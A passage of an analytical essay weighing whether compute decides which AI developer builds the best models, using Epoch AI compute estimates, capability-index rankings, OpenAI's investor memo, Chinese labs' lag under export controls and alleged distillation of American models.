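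Faster code also lets the same chips run more experiments, and newer AI models seem to be better at helping researchers write such code. In the pilot experiment behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than staff surveys, but the experiment covered one task with an easily measured goal.

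### Automated research and the lead in compute

Automation could make a lead in compute much more valuable. AI systems that do research run on chips themselves, so a company that relies on them needs compute both to have ideas and to test them. At present, two developers can employ equally good researchers even if one has ten times the chips. By Greenblatt's formula, the one with more chips then makes progress 2.8 times as fast. If AI did all the research, that developer could also run ten times as many AI researchers, and its progress would be ten times as fast. That result doesn't depend on the formula's exponents or on how easily one input replaces the other, because labour and compute have both grown by the same factor.

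This depends on ten times as many agents doing ten times as much useful research. Agents that tried similar ideas would waste much of their effort. If ten times the agents were worth only three times the labour, the richer developer would be about five times as fast as its rival. The rival could also copy some of the results, as followers do now.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a system that designs its own successor as a possible outcome of current trends, given enough compute. In the company's most extreme scenario, only compute limits the pace of progress, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had not reached that point because people still had to review the AI's code, and that review had become the new bottleneck. While such human bottlenecks remain, extra chips help less than the tenfold calculation suggests.

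A better model could also outweigh a modest gap in compute, because it may get more research done per chip and its developer can use it internally before anyone else has access. METR's findings are some evidence for this, since Anthropic roughly doubled its pace after a year in which it had less capacity than OpenAI. But no outsider has measured OpenAI's acceleration in the same way, so Anthropic may not have gained on OpenAI.

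The outlook is worse for developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI expects that the leaders could widen their advantage by running more of the best AI systems on research, even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The size of their current advantage is unclear. With human researchers of equal ability, ten times the compute makes progress 1.7 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, 2.8 times with Greenblatt's exponents, and 5.6 times with the exponent of 0.75 that the Chinese companies' budgets suggest. A developer could narrow this range by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover.

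## Compute and model quality at the five largest American developers

Without such an experiment, we can compare whole companies. Epoch AI has estimated the compute of the five developers that probably have the most: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI. If compute decides who has the best model, the five developers' ranking by compute should roughly match their ranking by model quality some months later.

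### How much compute each developer uses

The estimates are in H100-equivalents and cover research, training and inference together. The figures for 2024 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8-fold |
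| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0-fold |

The order is uncertain, especially at the top. There is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind, assuming the errors in the two estimates are independent. Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Epoch AI's documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher figure, 635,000, to allow for the chance that part of a new data centre was already running.

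OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, so Epoch AI's estimate for it starts from the 1.9 gigawatts it reported. The computing power this provides depends on the chips. A gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200s to equal about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. As a check, it also converted OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud compute, $16.3 billion, at typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the main estimate.

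Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic mainly on the 1.4 gigawatts given in OpenAI's April memo. About half of that probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. The same share of OpenAI's compute would be about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the low end of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic. But spending may understate the fleet, because Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, apparently all for Anthropic.

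Google and Meta own their chips, but their frontier AI work has to share them with the rest of the business. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of these were already installed and running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, where they compete with advertising, translation, maps and much else. DeepMind's share of the total is then:

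0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

This gives DeepMind about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, though its share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Its recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, probably used about half. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has said how many it installed there.

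It isn't always clear which company's total a chip should count toward. OpenAI's figure leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, and including them might raise the figure by as much as 25%. Anthropic's figure includes the equivalent chips at its cloud partners, which make up roughly 10% of its total. Counting these chips the same way for both companies would widen OpenAI's lead.

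### The "ballgame" memo and Anthropic's buying spree

OpenAI wrote its memo to investors just after Anthropic had overtaken it by run rate. Investors wanted fewer OpenAI shares because the company had spent so heavily on compute while Anthropic held back, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also been criticising the spending of unnamed rivals, and in December he said that some of them were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks.

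In the memo, OpenAI presented its spending as foresight. Kim reported that the memo showed OpenAI's capacity rising from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The company had identified more than 8 gigawatts for the coming years and planned to have 30 by 2030. It expected Anthropic to reach only 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Even if Anthropic reached the top of that range, OpenAI wrote, "our ramp is materially ahead and widening".

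OpenAI argued that compute had become "a product constraint". It said a developer without enough chips would eventually struggle to improve its products and serve its customers, while OpenAI could offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people. Kim agreed, having often found Claude unusable because of heavy demand.

OpenAI had an interest in persuading investors of this. Its figures for its own capacity are probably sound, since they fit its reported spending. Its figure for Anthropic's capacity is a competitor's estimate, and Epoch AI gives it a wider margin of error.

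Anthropic then bought compute much faster than OpenAI had predicted. Within about a week it agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The same month it expanded its deal with Google and signed one with CoreWeave, a cloud company. In May it rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which added about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Indiana campus added about 200,000 more in the first half of the year. These two alone would have brought Anthropic to nearly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

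Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI's capacity would then have roughly tripled in a year and Anthropic's would have grown about fourfold, more or less closing the gap that OpenAI expected to widen.

Epoch AI has not published an estimate for late 2026, so spending is the best available guide to what has happened since:

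| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $50 billion planned for the year |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | about $19 billion in nine months |

In court testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 spending at $50 billion. *The great compute crunch* (Whizy Kim, 2026) reports that in April, OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026. That leaves about $15 billion for Anthropic, which had spent more than that by the end of September.

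But Anthropic's spending probably grew faster than its supply of chips. Of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, $5 billion went on short-term commitments. These cost much more than multi-year contracts for similar compute, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). OpenAI was therefore right that Anthropic had reserved too little compute in advance, but Anthropic could make up much of the shortage within months by paying more.

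OpenAI still had larger contracts for future compute, totaling about $750 billion in September, compared with $517 billion for Anthropic (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*).

### The best models during 2026

OpenAI's larger capacity did not give it a steady lead in model quality. The two companies swapped first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index three times between April and November. The April scores come from Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which had confirmed only Claude's score with Epoch AI, and the June scores come from ProPakistani (2026). The later scores come from Lee and from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

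| 2026 | OpenAI's best model | Anthropic's best model |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro, 160 | Claude Fable 5, 161 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Claude Fable 5.1, 164 |
| November | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, and it also changed its statistical method in November. Only scores from the same date are comparable.

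Differences of one or two points mean little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. Using its new method, Epoch AI estimated in November that GPT-6 Astra had a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's five-point lead in November was more substantial, equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The 2025 gap in capacity, by contrast, implied that OpenAI would lead by about six weeks. OpenAI soon released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong found that it and Fable 5.2 held the top two places.

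The timing of two record scores on Epoch AI's index gives some support to the view that compute decides which developer leads. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls Astra the first "Stargate" model, a reference to OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. Astra set a record on the index, as one would expect if the new capacity helped. Anthropic broke that record about two months later, after its own large increase in compute.

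### A rank correlation for five developers

Comparing all five developers on one date requires a different index. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked developers by their best model on its Intelligence Index on 4 September 2026. Anthropic was first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta and SpaceXAI. Google was seventh, behind the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. The table leaves out the Chinese developers. Its compute figures date from about eight months before the ranking, to allow time for the chips to affect the models.

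| Developer | Rank by compute, end of 2025 | Rank by best model, September 2026 | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n developers with differences d between their ranks, the formula is:

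correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96/120, or 0.2. That is a weak positive relationship, but with five developers it is hardly evidence of anything. Of the 120 possible orders, 47 give a correlation of 0.2 or more, so a random order would reach that level 39% of the time.

Small changes in the comparison also change the result completely:

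| Compared with the September ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2024 | −0.3 |
| Compute at the end of 2025 | 0.2 |
| Compute at the end of 2025, with Google moved up to third | 0.7 |
| Compute at the end of 2025, without Google | 0.8 |
| Growth in compute during 2025 | 0.9 |

Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion. A correlation of 0.9 or more would occur by chance in only 4% of cases, but that figure applies to a single comparison chosen in advance, and there are five here. The growth rates for Google and Meta are also little better than guesses.

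The result also depends on the month. On Epoch AI's index in April, OpenAI ranked first among these developers, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro one point behind and Anthropic one point behind Google. The three ranked in the same order by compute, but their scores were so close that the match could easily be luck.

### SpaceXAI, Meta and Google

SpaceXAI is hard to reconcile with the view that compute decides which developer leads. It started in 2023 and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running at Colossus 1 by September 2024. By mid-2026, the two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX then rented much of this capacity to competitors. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, and the startup Reflection AI has a contract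 for $150 million a month.

These prices are very high. Google's chips probably amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so Google is paying around $4.50 an hour for each one. In August 2025, long contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for the same computing power. Rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which explains only a small part of the difference.

SpaceX presumably expected to earn more from these chips by renting them out than by giving them to its own researchers. That suggests SpaceXAI lacked something other than compute, such as good enough methods or enough customers. Its Grok 4 had already needed about five times the training compute of GPT-5 for similar performance. But the rentals also show how valuable compute is to a developer that can use it. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it could turn extra chips into revenue almost at once.

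The September ranking may also be too early to reflect how much SpaceXAI's data centres will eventually improve its models. A large part of Colossus 2 started running only around April 2026, and a new model takes months to train. After renting computing capacity to Anthropic, SpaceXAI still had up to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.6 scored 67% on one benchmark of business workflows, just behind GPT-6 Astra at 69%.

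Meta had plenty of chips before it had a competitive model. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, using about twice the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4. By the end of that year it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain that failure.

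Meta then hired researchers from rivals on very high pay and spent $15 billion to bring in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. Mark Zuckerberg promised the new group "industry-leading levels of compute". By September 2026 Meta was third on the Intelligence Index. It was also one of four developers on the index's cost frontier, meaning it had at least one model that no rival model outscored at the same or lower cost. Meta's recovery fits the compute view better than its earlier failure does, but Meta added people and chips at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

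Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the most compute and gets it cheaply because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not have to pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI suggests that an H100-equivalent may cost Google DeepMind less than a dollar an hour, so DeepMind may well have had more research compute than OpenAI in 2025. Yet the ranking of Google's models has varied widely. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored four points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and in April 2026 Google was almost level with OpenAI. By September it was behind two Chinese developers on the Intelligence Index.

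Part of the explanation may be that Google has promised many of its chips to others. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in its third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, more than DeepMind's total use at the end of 2025. But Google Cloud's customers also want these chips, and Google's willingness to pay SpaceX high prices suggests that it was still short of capacity. Epoch AI also mentions claims by industry observers that Google has lost some confidence in DeepMind, which could reduce DeepMind's share of the chips.

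Google has fallen behind in some areas, but its Gemini 4 Argon ranks first on a test of reading specialised charts, with 71.6%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. GPT-6 Astra scored 71% and Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%. If Gemini 4 did as well across many kinds of tasks, Google would fit the compute view much better than it did in September.

### Does compute bring success, or success bring compute?

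Even a strong correlation, such as the 0.9 between growth in compute and model quality, does not show which causes which. Anthropic's compute grew fastest in 2025, and by the following September it had the best model on the Intelligence Index. But its revenue run rate also grew about tenfold in 2025, and a company whose sales grow that quickly can afford more chips. In the first three months of 2026 the run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, just before Anthropic signed its deals with Amazon, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

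Developers sometimes get compute before they have the revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers are planning data centres that cost far more than their current profits. Its case study of Anthropic begins in November 2025, before the jump in revenue, and concludes that lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Investors and cloud companies pay for compute because they expect a developer to succeed. If they judge well, the developers that would have improved anyway will also get the most new chips.

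Total capacity is also a poor measure of the compute used to train a particular model. Much of that capacity goes to inference and experiments, in proportions that differ between companies, so the developer with the most capacity may not have used the most compute to train its best model. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its total capacity was roughly tripling. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed models released since early 2025, and it doesn't estimate how often chips sit idle.

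Finally, these five developers have too similar amounts of compute to show its full effect. A million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and even SpaceXAI had more than half a million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet was about 2.8 times as large as SpaceXAI's. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that gap equals about five months of growth, and a better method or a recent release could easily obscure it. Developers with a small fraction of this compute offer a stronger test, because a much larger gap should be harder to obscure.

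## Developers with far less compute: Chinese and open-weight models

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. These controls come close to a natural experiment on compute. Chinese developers have able researchers and read the same published papers as their American rivals, but have roughly a tenth of the compute. If compute decides who has the best model, they should stay behind for about as long as it takes to make up a tenfold gap, but if algorithms decide and spread quickly, they should be close behind and sometimes ahead.

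### The size of the compute gap

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) together, according to Epoch AI. Scaling up the two companies' part-year accounts to a full year gives about $240 million for MiniMax and $380 million for Z.ai, compared with Anthropic's $6.8 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger and can spend more, so one-tenth is only a rough figure for this group of developers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

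Individual training runs differ by similar amounts. These figures come from Epoch AI's data of May 2026, and the compute of GPT-5 and Grok 4 is a rough guess:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
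| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored two points lower than GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, but it came out almost six months later. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in the same month as Grok 4, scored within two points of it with about a hundredth of the compute, partly because Grok 4 was inefficient. Qwen3 also beat gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it was giving away, but Alibaba's methods were clearly competent.

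### What makes the experiment impure

Chinese developers have more compute than the US government intended. In the 15 months to June 2025, China reported buying $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia reported selling only $0.6 billion to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though it doesn't prove it. The $3.2 billion difference is about five times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on compute in a year. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, and some had stockpiles of chips. Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s.

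Copying also complicates the experiment, because Chinese developers can learn from American models that took far more compute to produce, and nobody knows how they would have done alone. Smuggling, renting, stockpiles and copying should all shorten the lag. Without them, a tenfold gap in compute would probably have left Chinese models further behind than they are.

Chinese developers have less compute partly because of the export controls and partly because they earn less. Six leading Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax) had combined AI revenue of about $11 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without the controls, most of the six could not have bought as many Nvidia chips as their American rivals. The cause of the shortage matters for judging the effect of the export controls, but it matters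 less for judging how important compute is, since the companies were short of it either way.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It released V3, a general model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model based on V3, on 20 January 2025, and it published the weights of both. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day because investors wondered whether AI developers needed so many chips.

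Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It guesses that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took ten times as much, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later stages of training.

Several methods helped DeepSeek use less computation and memory. V3's mixture-of-experts design cut the arithmetic of training to about an eighteenth of what an ordinary model of that size would need. Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model runs by compressing what it stores about the text so far. For reinforcement learning, many developers train a second model to judge the first one's progress. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, avoids this by comparing several answers to the same problem.

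DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3's training cost startled investors. The company had multiplied 2.79 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is believable for the final run. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so over those hours each chip would have averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a third of the chip's peak speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

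But the figure left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's own report stated, and it also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. If DeepSeek, like MiniMax and Z.ai, used more compute for experiments than for final runs, including research compute alone would more than double the figure. In September 2026, US agencies alleged that DeepSeek had also used the outputs of American models and that this let it understate its cost, as Osmonbekov reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026).

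Liang still thought compute mattered. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because weaker model design and training doubled the amount they needed and getting less out of their data doubled it again.

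R1 was also further from the frontier than it seemed. Epoch AI gives it a score of 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, and 143 for the full o1, released one month earlier. OpenAI had already announced o3, which scored 147, in December 2024, but didn't release it until April. Reasoning was a new technique that gave unusually large gains at first, so a follower could improve very quickly by adopting it.

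### How many months behind

According to Epoch AI, American developers built every model that led its index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag was about the same in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max both scored 150, which GPT-5 had reached eight months before. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored just under 152, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scored 159. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro is almost seven months.

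*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two measures of the lag. The five months is the time since a leader reached the follower's present level, and the seven months is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's level. The two diverge when the leader has just made a large jump.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure, estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was only about two months. V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished software test, and 46% to 79% on unpublished reasoning puzzles. On CAISI's scale, which covers all the tests, GPT-5.5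 has about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task. CAISI is an agency of a rival government, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag is a second measure of how far Chinese developers trail. Epoch AI put this lag at three months and seven points in October 2025, and at four months and eight points for January to May 2026. The lag also depends on which developers release their weights. Meta used to champion open models but released Muse Spark in 2026 without open weights, and Alibaba has been moving in the same direction.

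In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that China had caught up. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a cushion of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made the same case in a report summarised in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

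Other results were less dramatic. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. In a joint test of hacking ability, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 well below the American frontier. K3 was given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and failed to use any of them to run its own code on the target, while the best models succeeded with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

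The results since then conflict. On LiveBench, a public set of reasoning and knowledge tests, the leading Chinese model trailed the leading US model by 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to Bloomberg research relayed in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). But LiveBench scores can't go above 100, so strong models bunch near the top. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more points. Early outside tests of V4.1 Flash pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026).

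On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth in late October, three points behind the leader (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). By 30 November it was 11th and 18 points behind (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 between those dates, but it beat the previous record on Epoch AI's index by only five points. A change in Artificial Analysis' tests might explain part of the increase, so the two figures may overstate how much the gap grew.

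Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was about six or seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Open-weight models also struggled with even the well-defined tasks when Epoch AI tried using models for its own work.

The evidence up to October suggests a fairly constant lag of four to eight months, shorter on popular public tests and longer on unpublished or difficult ones. It is unclear whether the lag is now widening. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said early in 2026 that the gap might be growing, and Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

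### The lag that theory predicts

Under the time-lead formula, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of seven to 11 months at the recent pace of progress, depending on how fast shared methods improve. The observed lag is seven months or less.

The formula can also convert a lag into a compute gap. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a lag of t years corresponds to a g^t-fold gap in effective compute. With twelvefold growth, seven months corresponds to a 4.3-fold gap, so the Chinese developers have done as well as if they had about a quarter of the leaders' compute rather than a tenth. Something therefore made their compute about 2.3 times as effective. That factor would be 4.4 with a lag of four months and 1.9 with a lag of eight.

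These factors depend heavily on the growth rate. If methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows 40-fold a year, and a tenfold gap in compute should produce a lead of only about seven months. The gap in compute alone would then explain the lag.

### Inventing and copying

The first route Epoch AI describes for catching up is to invent better methods faster than the leaders. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had reduced the work involved in attention by a factor of ten. He thought they had looked for such savings because they had less compute, whereas American developers had at first simply used more chips.

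Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that new designs, data and training recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, which came out about a year earlier. Most estimates of yearly progress across the field are at least that high, so this gain would not have brought Moonshot closer to the leaders.

The leaders can also outbid their rivals for researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI suggests this pay gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

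The second route is to copy the leaders' methods. Even knowing that something can be done helps a follower, and several developers released reasoning models within months of o1. But the leaders can also copy DeepSeek's published methods, and use them with ten times the compute.

### What distillation can and can't do

Distillation is the only one of Epoch AI's three routes that clearly favours the developer with less compute. DeepSeek demonstrated it by using R1's outputs to train smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. The table compares them on AIME, a school mathematics competition, on a set of contest problems called MATH, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

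| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model scored almost as high as R1 on MATH but nearly a third lower on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed severalfold for GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more for MATH. The GPQA estimate is the better guide for a developer that wants a generally capable model.

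Two other cases suggest several-fold savings in compute. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the full ones, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse, however, on tests of factual recall.

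Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. OpenAI made similar accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

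Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface (Just Security). In September 2026, three US agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement" (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

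Even if every accusation is true, we can't tell from the number of requests how much distillation improved the models. The release dates suggest limits on its contribution. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot had time to use Fable 5's outputs in the last stages of training, but it must have begun training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters before Fable 5 came out. The agencies also listed Grok 4 among DeepSeek's sources, but it came out six months after the original R1, so it can't have contributed to that model. Mowshowitz argues that Moonshot would have distilled even if doing so helped only a little.

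### Ingenuity or scarcity

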